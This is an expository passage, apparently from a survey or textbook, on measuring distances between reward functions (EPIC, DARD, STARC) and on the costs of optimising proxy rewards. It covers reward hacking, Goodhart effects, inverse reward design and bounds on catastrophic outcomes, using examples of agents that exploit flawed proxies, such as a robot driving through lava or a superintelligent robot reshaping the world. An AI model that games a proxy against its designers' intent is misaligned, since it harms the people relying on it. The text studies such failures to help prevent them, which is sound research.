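A better distance should ignore differences between rewards that don't affect any choice between policies. In a fixed environment, these differences come from the three changes already described: positive scaling, redistribution of reward between an action's possible next states, and potential shaping, which adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

Suppose the robot slips on a wet floor once in ten crossings. One reward subtracts 10 points for each slip, and another subtracts 1 point for every crossing. Every policy has the same return under both. When the floor dries, only the second reward still discourages crossing it, so the two may favour different routes. Redistribution can also give any value to a transition that never happens.

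Ranking all policies identically is a stricter condition than having the same best policy, as the robot that waits in the kitchen shows. Even so, most of a reward function has no effect on the ranking. With 32 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 entries, but only 32 × 3 = 96 dimensions remain after removing shaping and redistribution. Within those 96, only the direction affects the ranking, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant changes only its length.

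### EPIC and DARD

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance that ignores shaping and scaling and does not require training a policy. They named it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first puts each reward into a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The expectation draws the states *S* and *S′* and the action *A* independently from fixed distributions. If shaping raises the potential of *s* by 5, then *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) and the average reward for leaving *s* both fall by 5. The formula subtracts that average, so the changes cancel. The term with *R*(*s′*, *A*, *S′*) likewise cancels changes in the potential of *s′*, and the last term removes what is left, including any constant.

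The distance is then

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. Correlation ignores scale. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

In one small grid, for example, two rewards have the same best policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the best policy for one of them takes a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cliff that carries a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, although a training run without slipping would show no difference.

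Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret under R_A of the best policy for R_B is at most

16 K ‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of the reward. The constant *K* depends on coverage. For every transition, *K* times its probability under the coverage distribution must be at least its probability at any time under either best policy. If coverage is uniform, *K* could be as large as the number of entries in the reward function. With 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, the factor multiplying ‖R_A‖₂D could then reach about 1.3 million. The bound guarantees that regret vanishes as the distance does, but it gives little idea of the regret at the distances one actually finds.

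Whether EPIC detects Mirage also depends on coverage. Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.017 when the transitions come from random wandering and less than 0.0001 when they come from an expert. The distance is 0.397 when they come from a mixture of the two, which gets past the wall and then strays from the goal.

For rewards learned in the ordinary way, the distances predicted training results well. Under random coverage, two learned rewards at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 produced agents that did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. Two others, at 0.57 and 0.78, produced agents about as bad as Mirage's. The pattern also held in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

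Because EPIC draws its states independently, it evaluates rewards on transitions that can't happen, such as a robot jumping from one end of the house to the other. A handwritten reward may have a sensible value there. A learned one can have any value, because its training data contained nothing similar. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called DARD that uses a model of the environment to stay closer to real transitions:

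C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here the model draws *S′* from the states that can follow *s*, and *S″* from those that can follow *s′*. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC. Only the last term can still involve an impossible transition, because *S″* may not be reachable from *S′*.

In a simulated task of steering between bouncing balls, a neural network learned to reproduce a shaped version of the true reward. Agents trained on the learned reward did as well as agents trained on the shaped reward. With random coverage, the learned reward's distance from the true reward was 0.69 under EPIC but 0.03 under DARD. On a robot-arm task, a reward learned from comparisons led to an average return of 33, against 82 for a reward fitted directly to numerical values. Under EPIC, the comparison-based reward was slightly closer to the true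 reward than the fitted one was (0.165 against 0.182), but under DARD it was further away (0.064 against 0.050).

DARD compares each transition with its neighbours, so it measures mostly noise when the neighbours all have nearly the same reward. Wulfe and colleagues found that this happens in robotics tasks with short time steps and smooth rewards. They also give no bound on regret.

### STARC

Skalse and colleagues started from the regret guarantee they wanted and worked out which distances provide it. They call these distances STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics, and calculating one takes three steps.

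1. Canonicalise: apply a linear function *c* that gives two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only by shaping and redistribution.
2. Normalise: divide *c*(*R*) by its size, *n*(*c*(*R*)), to remove the scale. If *c*(*R*) is zero everywhere, the reward treats all policies alike, and it stays as it is.
3. Measure: calculate the distance between the two results with any norm, or with a measure that agrees with a norm up to constant factors.

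One way to canonicalise is to choose any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and calculate

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)]

where V^π(*s*) is the expected return from state *s* under π, and the expectation is over the next states *S′* that can follow *s* and *a*. Averaging over next states removes redistribution, and V^π acts as a potential that removes shaping. What remains is the amount gained by taking action *a* once and then following π, instead of following π from the start. Calculating it requires only samples from the environment, not a full model.

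A distance *d* is *sound* if a small distance guarantees a small loss. More exactly, there must be a constant *U* such that whenever R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

Here J₁ is the return under R₁, and the maximum and minimum are over all policies. The left side is the return lost under R₁ by moving from π₁ to π₂. The term in brackets is the range of returns under R₁, so the inequality limits the loss as a share of that range.

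A distance is *complete* if a large distance guarantees that a large loss is possible. There must be a positive constant *L* such that for any two rewards, some pair of policies has J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) and

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

If both rewards treat all policies alike, the distance between them must also be zero.

As before, the parcel robot loses all of B's range by moving from Careful to Fast, a normalised regret of 1, but only 0.3 of A's range by moving from Fast to Careful. However, B also ranks Idle above Fast, and moving from Fast to Idle loses all 10 points available under A. Soundness covers every move that raises the return under the other reward, including moves to policies far from optimal, so the worst normalised regret is 1 in both directions.

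The next two rewards differ less, subtracting 0.8 and 1.2 points per broken vase. Fast earns 6.8 under the lower penalty and 5.2 under the higher, Careful earns 6.2 and 5.8, and Idle earns 0 under both. Fast is best under the lower penalty and Careful is best under the higher, but moving from Fast to Careful loses only 0.6 of the 6.8 points available under the lower penalty, or 9%. Among moves that don't reduce the score under the higher penalty, the worst is from Fast to a blend that uses Careful on about 90% of shifts and Idle on the rest. This blend scores the same as Fast under the higher penalty but loses 1.24 points under the lower one, or 18% of the range. The worst case in the other direction is also 18%.

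Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC metric is both sound and complete, and that any two distances with both properties are equivalent up to constants. This means that for some positive ℓ and *u*,

ℓ d₁(R₁, R₂) ≤ d₂(R₁, R₂) ≤ u d₁(R₁, R₂)

for every pair of rewards. Geometrically, the achievable visitation frequencies form a solid with flat sides, and each reward points in some direction across it. The worst-case loss depends on the angle between the two directions once the irrelevant dimensions are gone, and every STARC metric measures that angle up to constants. The constants can differ between environments, however, and two equivalent metrics can still disagree about which of two learned rewards is closer to the true one.

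EPIC is neither sound nor complete in this sense. Soundness can fail when both rewards share a large random component. Suppose the weather changes at random at every step, with sun and rain equally likely whatever the robot does, and both A and B now also add 1,000 points for sun and subtract 1,000 for rain. The extra points average zero for every policy, so the regrets do not change. But they dominate the correlation, which makes the EPIC distance between A and B almost zero, although the worst normalised regret is still 1. Gleave and colleagues' bound remains true because it is proportional to the size of the reward, which is now very large because of the weather points. Completeness fails because EPIC does not remove redistribution, so it can assign a positive distance to the two wet-floor rewards even though they rank all policies identically in that house. DARD is not complete either,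 since its last term can include rewards for impossible transitions.

This comparison is a little unfair to EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues designed to work when the environment may change. For that use, EPIC should separate the wet-floor rewards, because they disagree once the floor is dry. Gleave and colleagues also note that no distance can put a lower bound on regret in every environment. If the next state never depends on the action, for example, all policies do equally well, so regret is always zero. STARC metrics avoid this limit by applying to one environment at a time. A STARC distance of zero in the wet house therefore guarantees nothing in the dry one.

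### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 ways of measuring the distance between rewards, using 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. For each measure, they calculated how closely the distance between two rewards correlated with the regret between their best policies.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
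|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, with the same norm as EPIC and DARD | 0.856 |
| STARC, with sums of absolute values instead | 0.873 |

The choice of norm mattered more for EPIC, whose canonical form gave a correlation of only 0.052 with one combination of norms. With the same norms, the STARC canonical form did better than EPIC's in 40 of 42 cases. Still, the original EPIC comes fairly close to STARC in these environments, although it lacks the guarantee. Random rewards are unlikely to contain anything like the weather term, so an average over them gives little information about the cases where the guarantee would matter most.

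In a second experiment, Skalse and colleagues used Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous positions, where they had to use samples to estimate the distance between rewards. On their scale, equivalent rewards should be 0 apart, unrelated rewards about 1.41 and opposite rewards 2.

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.897 |
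| True reward plus a second, less valuable target | 1.257 |
| Random reward | 1.378 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.706 |

The order is right, but the first estimate should be 0. Skalse and colleagues think it is too high because the calculation adds up absolute values, so random errors accumulate instead of cancelling. Someone with only the figure of 0.897 could not tell whether the rewards were equivalent or quite different, so the soundness inequality is of no practical use here. In a version of the same environment, Wulfe and colleagues measured EPIC and DARD distances of zero, to the precision they report, between the true reward and a shaped copy. Their shaping was simpler, based on the distance to the target, but the contrast suggests that the distance with the best guarantees may not be the easiest to estimate.

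### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning works out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. It has to assume something about how the two are related. A common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which the agent takes action *a* in state *s* with a probability proportional to

exp(β Q*(s, a))

where Q* is the best return still achievable after the action, and β controls how reliably the agent chooses well. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how wrong the inferred reward can be if such an assumption is slightly wrong. They measured the error with a STARC metric scaled to run from 0 to 1.

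A wrong value of β does no harm, because it only changes the scale of the inferred reward. But even a small error in the discount factor can leave the inferred reward at least 0.5 away from the true one in any environment where actions make a difference. Skalse and Abate describe rewards this far apart as nearly orthogonal, although 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees on their scale.

Potential shaping causes the problem. Suppose an algorithm assumes γ = 0.99 when the true value is 0.98. It can add any shaping term calculated with 0.99 to its inferred reward without changing the behaviour it predicts, so it can't use the data to rule the term out. At the true discount factor, however, the term no longer cancels. If the potential Φ is 1,000 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, the term leaves (0.99 − 0.98) × 1,000 = 10 points for every step that ends in the kitchen. A larger Φ would leave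 more, until the inferred reward depended almost entirely on being in the kitchen.

A slightly wrong model of the environment has the same effect through redistribution. Adding 9,000 points for a slip and subtracting 1,000 for a safe crossing leaves the average reward unchanged if the robot slips on 10% of crossings. If it actually slips on 11%, the same change raises the average reward by 100 points per crossing.

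Small errors in the observed behaviour can also make the inferred reward badly wrong. An agent that slightly prefers one of two actions might choose it 50.25% of the time, and an agent with the opposite preference 49.75%, so an error of half a percentage point reverses the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model of behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality, is robust to such errors.

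These are worst-case results, and a single bad pair of rewards is enough to produce them. An algorithm that favours simple rewards might never choose the one with 1,000 points in the kitchen. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of possible rewards can restore robustness, provided the true reward stays in the set. The result about small errors in behaviour is also partly due to the normalisation, which is another form of the scale problem. A STARC metric treats a faint preference like a strong one, so reversing a faint preference counts as a complete error, even if it would make little difference to the agent.

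### When ranking policies correctly is not enough

Soundness limits what an agent can lose by moving to a policy that the wrong reward ranks higher. It doesn't show whether training will find such a policy or how long that will take. In the task with bouncing balls, agents trained on the true reward averaged 9.6, while those trained on the shaped version averaged 12.0 under the true reward, even though the EPIC and DARD distances between the two rewards are both zero.

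Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, develop this into a broader objection. They study policy gradient methods, which train most language models that learn by reinforcement. These methods raise the probability of outputs that earn more than the current average and lower that of the rest. In their simplest model, there is one prompt and a fixed list of possible outputs. Each output *y* has a score, its probability π(*y*) is proportional to the exponential of the score, and the score changes at the rate

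π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

A common output's score therefore rises much faster than a rare one's. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1 and an initial probability of 0.1%, a mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.818, so the mediocre output's score rises at a rate of 0.162 and the best output's at 0.0018, about 90 times more slowly. The model soon produces the mediocre output almost every time, and after that its scores hardly change.

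A proxy reward that also gives the mediocre output −1 avoids this problem, because only the best output is then above average. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes that the outputs have nothing in common. If the mediocre output resembles the best one, learning it may help.

They sort errors in a proxy reward by their effect on this kind of training:

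| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A wrong value that is still below the initial average, for an output that isn't the best | Harmless |
| A wrong value for an output the model almost never produces | Harmless |
| A low value for a mediocre output that is more common than the best one | Can speed up training |
| A middling value for a bad output that is more common than the best one | Can slow down training |
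| A higher value for a bad output than for the best one | Can lead to reward hacking |

The helpful error in the example is serious when measured by regret. The proxy ranks the mediocre output equal to the bad ones, so it allows a move from 0.8 to −1, which loses 1.8 of a possible 2 points. The worst normalised regret is therefore 0.9, and a complete distance has to reflect it. However, multiplying the true reward by 0.01 leaves every STARC distance at zero, even though it makes training take 100 times as long in this model.

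The objection does not contradict the STARC theorems, which apply to any learning method and so must cover the worst move that the wrong reward permits. Shang and colleagues assume a particular method and starting policy, and under those assumptions they can predict which moves will happen. An error that is harmless because the model almost never produces the affected output may become harmful with a different model or much longer training.

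Shang and colleagues' experiments with language models suggest that such predictions are still difficult. They trained four models with each of 13 reward models, which are learned reward functions usually fitted to human comparisons, and used another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it ranks the preferred answer first. Shang and colleagues changed this measure to ignore a mistake if every rejected answer scores below the language model's current average. The new measure usually predicted the improvement from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

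Shang and colleagues also tested whether to give credit for partly correct answers. Each prompt came with two instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, training with half points could teach it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two instructions were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work well. The all-or-nothing reward needs some fully correct answers at the start. In an experiment they cite where there were almost none, starting with partial credit and switching to all-or-nothing later worked better than using all-or-nothing throughout.

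## What optimising a proxy reward can cost (2017 onward)

A designer who writes a reward function usually has particular situations in mind, and the function may be wrong outside them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence about the true reward rather than as its definition. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain no lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it. A robot that optimises her reward function as written will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

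Their agent asks which true rewards would have made Alice's function a good choice on the training maps. If *w* is the true reward and w̃ the proxy, the likelihood is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β J_w(π_w̃))

Here π_w̃ is the policy that the designer expects the proxy to produce in the training environment, and β expresses how reliably designers choose good proxies. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β J_w(π_w̃)) / Z(w)

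where Z(*w*) is the total of the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written. Without Z(*w*), a true reward that gave every behaviour a high score would look likely whatever the designer wrote. Dividing by it means that only the differences between proxies matter, so a true reward becomes less plausible the more regret the written proxy would have caused under it.

Suppose the parcel robot's owner could have written either reward A or reward B, each is equally likely to be the true one, and β is 1. If the owner was thinking of a house with vases, writing A while meaning B would have lost 6 points. Under the model, the probability of that mistake is 1/(1 + e⁶), or 0.25%, so a robot that receives A assigns B a probability of about 0.3%. If the owner was thinking of a house without vases, both proxies lead to Fast, so the choice of A is no evidence about vases and the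 probability of B stays at one half.

Calculating Z(*w*) exactly requires solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. An approximation that needs less computation is to optimise the proxy in the training environment, treat the resulting behaviour as a set of β expert demonstrations, and apply inverse reinforcement learning to them.

### Acting on the uncertainty

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of plausible rewards and choose the trajectory with the highest worst-case return across the sample, because planning for the average reward would ignore how much the rewards differ. This maximin rule makes the choice depend on each reward's zero point, which is usually an arbitrary result of how someone encoded the features.

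They therefore subtract a reference value from the returns under each reward. One candidate was the value of the initial state, which makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. Another was a smoothed version of the best achievable return. Subtracting the best return itself would turn maximin into minimax regret. A third, the value of the average behaviour in training, worked best, probably because the test maps closely resembled the training maps. Letting the worst-case reward change at every step also helped, because a single sampled reward for the whole trajectory has to penalise every dangerous terrain at once.

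In the experiments, lava covered 5% of each test map. The cautious agent avoided lava much more reliably than a robot that took the proxy literally, even when the agent saw only raw sensor readings and had no category for lava. Both did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The cautious agent had to explain behaviour planned from the classifier's labels using a reward that was a weighted sum of the raw readings, which made it harder to work out what remained uncertain.

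The same caution would keep the robot away from an unexpected pot of gold. The method also assumes that the prior includes the true reward, or something close to it, and that designers' errors are random rather than systematic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only rewards that are weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops that restriction, provided one can put a prior on the true reward and approximate the posterior. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats each as additional evidence about the true reward. An owner who wrote one reward for the empty house and another for the house with vases would give the robot the information it lacked.

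### Proxies that leave something out

Most agents take their reward literally. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when this is certain to do harm if the reward omits something people care about. Their model describes the state of the world as a list of attributes. True utility increases with each attribute, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Every attribute uses up some of a limited resource, which restricts the possible states.

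One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its true utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. None of the four can fall below 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If the four start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, utility is 16. Optimising the proxy first raises revenue and engagement until the squares add up to 100, then raises them further by lowering diversity and well-being equally. Utility rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the other two are at 0.

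The damage is limited here because diversity and well-being cannot go below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is about attributes that can fall much further. It assumes that for every level *u*, the feasible states with utility of at least *u* form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad. Then, for any *u*, completely optimising any proxy that omits an attribute reduces utility to *u* or lower, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

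The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those with a utility of at least *u*. Such a state exists because the set is closed and bounded. Shifting a few resources from an omitted attribute to one in the proxy raises the proxy score, so the best state for the proxy must lie outside the set. This step fails if the omitted attribute is already at its minimum, or if it uses no resources that the proxy's attributes need.

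The boundedness assumption also matters. If the resource limited the sum of the four attributes instead of the sum of their squares, the system could trade well-being for revenue indefinitely at a constant rate without changing total utility. Harm becomes certain when each additional unit of an attribute adds less utility or uses more of the resource than the last.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to prevent the harm. If the agent can hold the omitted attributes fixed, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in utility. If people can also replace the proxy regularly, so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most and least per unit of resource, the process converges to the best possible state. However, it is hard to hold an open-ended list of omitted attributes fixed. Attainable utility preservation is an attempt to approximate this.

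A proxy reward can also lead to a bad outcome when it includes every attribute people value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) follows a suggestion from *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) and studies proxies that increase with each of these attributes but trade them off differently than people do. It calls a state optimising if no attribute can rise without another falling. When the attributes are bounded, the worst optimising state maximises some proxy of this kind. For a restaurant agent that cares about both meals served and customer satisfaction, that state could be the one with the most meals and no satisfaction. Including both attributes guarantees only that the agent doesn't sacrifice one without gaining more of the other.

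### Proxies that can never mislead

A designer might settle for a simpler proxy that is incomplete but safe, in the sense that improving it never makes things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

and unhackable otherwise. An unhackable proxy may treat two policies as equal when the true reward does not, but it never reverses a ranking. Rewards that rank all policies identically are unhackable, and so is any pair in which one reward treats all policies alike. They asked whether there are any other cases.

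In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point. A proxy that gives 1 point each for only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot never chooses rooms at random. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the two rooms are worth more.

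The first proxy is no longer safe if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. Cleaning the attic with probability one half, and nothing otherwise, earns 0.5 on average under both. Switching from the kitchen to this random policy therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including stochastic ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them treats all policies alike. The proof relies on return being linear in the visitation frequencies, so that each reward defines a fixed direction in the space of frequencies. If two rewards have different directions, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. The proof needs a set of policies that leaves room for a small step in any direction. A set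 containing only policies close to the best one for the proxy can meet this condition, so restricting attention to well-trained agents doesn't rule out hacking.

With a finite list of policies, there may be no nearby policy to step to. Skalse and colleagues show that every reward then has an unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently but still distinguishes some of them. One can find it by gradually changing the reward towards one that reverses the ranking of two policies, and stopping when they tie.

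The definition is strict because it is symmetrical. A dishwashing robot's proxy counts as hackable if some policy that leaves the dishes dirty would solve climate change, even though nobody needs to worry that training will miss that policy. Skalse and colleagues say that the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Whether it does depends on the path that training takes.

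### Why the true return rises and then falls

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. When a proxy reward is optimised, the true return often rises at first and falls only later. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this with the geometry of visitation frequencies. Training moves through the solid of achievable frequencies roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises too. When training reaches a side of the solid, it has to turn and follow the surface, and this new direction may lower the true return.

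The parcel robot is a two-dimensional example of this. If we count only deliveries and breakages, its possible behaviours form a triangle with Fast, Careful and Idle at the corners. Suppose the proxy reward is A, the true reward is B, and training starts with an equal blend of the three behaviours.

| Stage of training | Deliveries (return under A) | Vases broken | Return under B |
|---|---|---|---|
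| Start, equal blend | 5.67 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Edge between Careful and Fast | 7.67 | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| End, always Fast | 10 | 4 | −2 |

At first, training adds deliveries without breaking more vases. Once it reaches the edge of the triangle, each further delivery breaks another vase, which raises A by 1 and lowers B by 2.

A designer who knows that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy can stop in time. If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy, its angle with the true reward is at most φ + θ. The step is safe as long as this is below 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ > sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop when

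gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy

where the length excludes any part of the reward that doesn't affect the ranking of policies. In the triangle, A has a length of 1 and lies about 72 degrees from B, so the threshold is 0.95. The first stretch gains 1 point per unit of distance and the second only 0.71, so training stops at the edge with a return of 2.67 under B.

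Stopping prevents the fall but leaves a regret of 1.33, because Careful would have earned 4. If the true reward turns out to be A, stopping gives up 2.33 points. The guarantee also depends on the designer not underestimating the angle, which is one of the STARC distances and so at least measures the right kind of difference. A designer who believed that the true reward was within 30 degrees of A would use a threshold of 0.5, and training would continue to Fast. Karwowski and colleagues show that an underestimated angle can, in the worst case, leave the designer no better off than without the rule. Their claim that the stopping point has the best worst case along the training path also holds only if the proxy gain per unit of distance keeps falling. Steepest ascent has this property, and they expect most training methods to have it approximately.

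The experiments used small grids, trees and random environments, with proxies that mixed the true reward and a random one in varying proportions. In 19.3% of about 30,000 runs, the true return rose at first and then fell. Early stopping prevented every such fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment.

### Mistaking a means for an end

A small angle between two rewards does not guarantee that optimising one will do well on the other. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs an environment with three states. In the common state, the reward is 0 and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. The next state is a stepping stone with a reward of −1, where the agent can stay indefinitely. From there it can move to the goal, which gives a large reward *M* and sends it back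 to the common state. The paper scores policies by average reward per step instead of discounted return.

With *M* = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, a full circuit lasts 102 steps on average and earns 999, or 9.8 per step. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives 50 points for the stepping stone, because the stepping stone leads to the goal. Under this proxy, the agent can earn 50 per step by staying there and only about 10 by completing the circuit, so it stays. Its true average is then −1, the lowest possible. The directions of the two rewards differ by only 2.6 degrees, but the agent can rarely be at the goal, which makes the set of achievable behaviours so flat that a slight change in direction moves the result of training to the opposite corner.

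Marklund and colleagues call this error conflation of reward and value, where V*(*s*) is a state's value, the future reward it leads to relative to the average. A proxy r̂ conflates the two to degree β if, apart from its scale and an added constant,

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V*

For any fixed degree above zero, the proxy's best policy stays on the stepping stone if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough. In the numerical example, a β of about 1.1% is enough. Potential shaping also rewards the agent for reaching promising states, but it takes that reward back when the agent leaves and gives no further reward for staying.

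Reward models can acquire this error from ordinary human choices. People who choose vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables or may only want to be healthy. The usual learning method assumes that they compare only the rewards within the two options, not what they expect afterwards. Marklund and colleagues prove that the method learns V* instead of the reward if people choose according to future value, each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and the data is unlimited. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes an agent that learned the video game Montezuma's Revenge from human comparisons. The agent needed to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stopped at the top of the ladder.

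The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever the agent can visit the most rewarding states only rarely but can remain in a poorly rewarded state that leads to them, though they have not proved a general result. A real reward model is also unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

### How much a proxy would have to convey

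In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) aim to cover proxies of every kind. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Once the agent knows the environment fully, it works out the best policy for the proxy.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. For example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected true reward from fully optimising a reward function chosen without such information. They expect V̄ to be far below V₀, because a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary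 goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two.

With true rewards between −1 and 1, their theorem gives the minimum information that a proxy must carry about the true reward to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2) / p

D(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises that best uninformed reward function. Each outcome has a highest probability with which a capable agent could bring it about in a given environment. The quantity *p* is this probability averaged over the possible environments, for the outcome where that average is largest.

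The division by *p* is central to the argument. Suppose every outcome belongs to one of 1,000 groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the proxy has to pick out a good outcome in each of the 1,000 groups. The proof adds up the information needed for each group. This is valid only because the proof assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other, however similar.

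Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement is prohibitive, since describing one outcome might take terabytes and a proxy might need to cover millions or billions of them. The formula gives such numbers only under extreme assumptions. With a threshold of 0.5, a V̄ + σ̄/2 of 0.01 and a *p* of one in a billion, it requires about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. The requirement depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one outcome in a million is safe, picking out a safe one takes about 20 bits. A low bound shows neither that a proxy of that size would be safe nor that a safe proxy is infeasible.

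A second theorem covers an agent that generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and *p* then refers to the easiest group to attain. Marklund and colleagues expect *p* to stay tiny because they assume that when one outcome in a group is attainable, so are all the others. If different members of a group are attainable in different environments, the group as a whole is much easier to reach. For instance, some outcome with an intact house is attainable in almost any environment, so *p* is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits.

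Their third result is about weaker agents. It starts with the uniform distribution P₀ over the best uninformed policies and shifts probability towards policies with a higher proxy return:

P(π) ∝ P₀(π) exp(λ × expected proxy reward of π)

The number λ measures how hard the agent optimises. However little information the designer can convey, some proxy and some positive λ give expected performance above V₀, provided that the uninformed policies are not always equally good in practice. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law because too little and too much optimisation both lower performance.

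The theorem doesn't guarantee such a λ for every proxy. If Fast, Careful and Idle start out equally likely and A is the proxy, the expected return under B begins at 0.67 and falls as soon as λ rises above zero, because most of the probability goes to Fast. Steepest ascent from the same starting point did better because it first moved probability from both Fast and Idle to Careful, so the way an agent limits its optimisation can matter as much as how far it optimises.

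### Three standards for the same behaviour

Results about proxy rewards define failure by comparing the agent with different policies. Regret compares it with the best policy for the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues compare it with a reference policy, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues adopt the same definition. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy is hackable if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing the agent with an uninformed policy.

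Suppose the reference policy is the parcel robot's older, hand-programmed routine, which earns 3 under B. An untrained robot delivers nothing and breaks nothing, so it earns 0. The owner sets the threshold for catastrophe just below that, at −1.

| How often the robot goes Fast instead of Careful | Return under B | Regret | Worse than the reference policy? | Below the catastrophe threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
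| Never | 4 | 0 | No | No |
| One shift in ten | 3.4 | 0.6 | No | No |
| Every other shift | 1 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Every shift | −2 | 6 | Yes | Yes |

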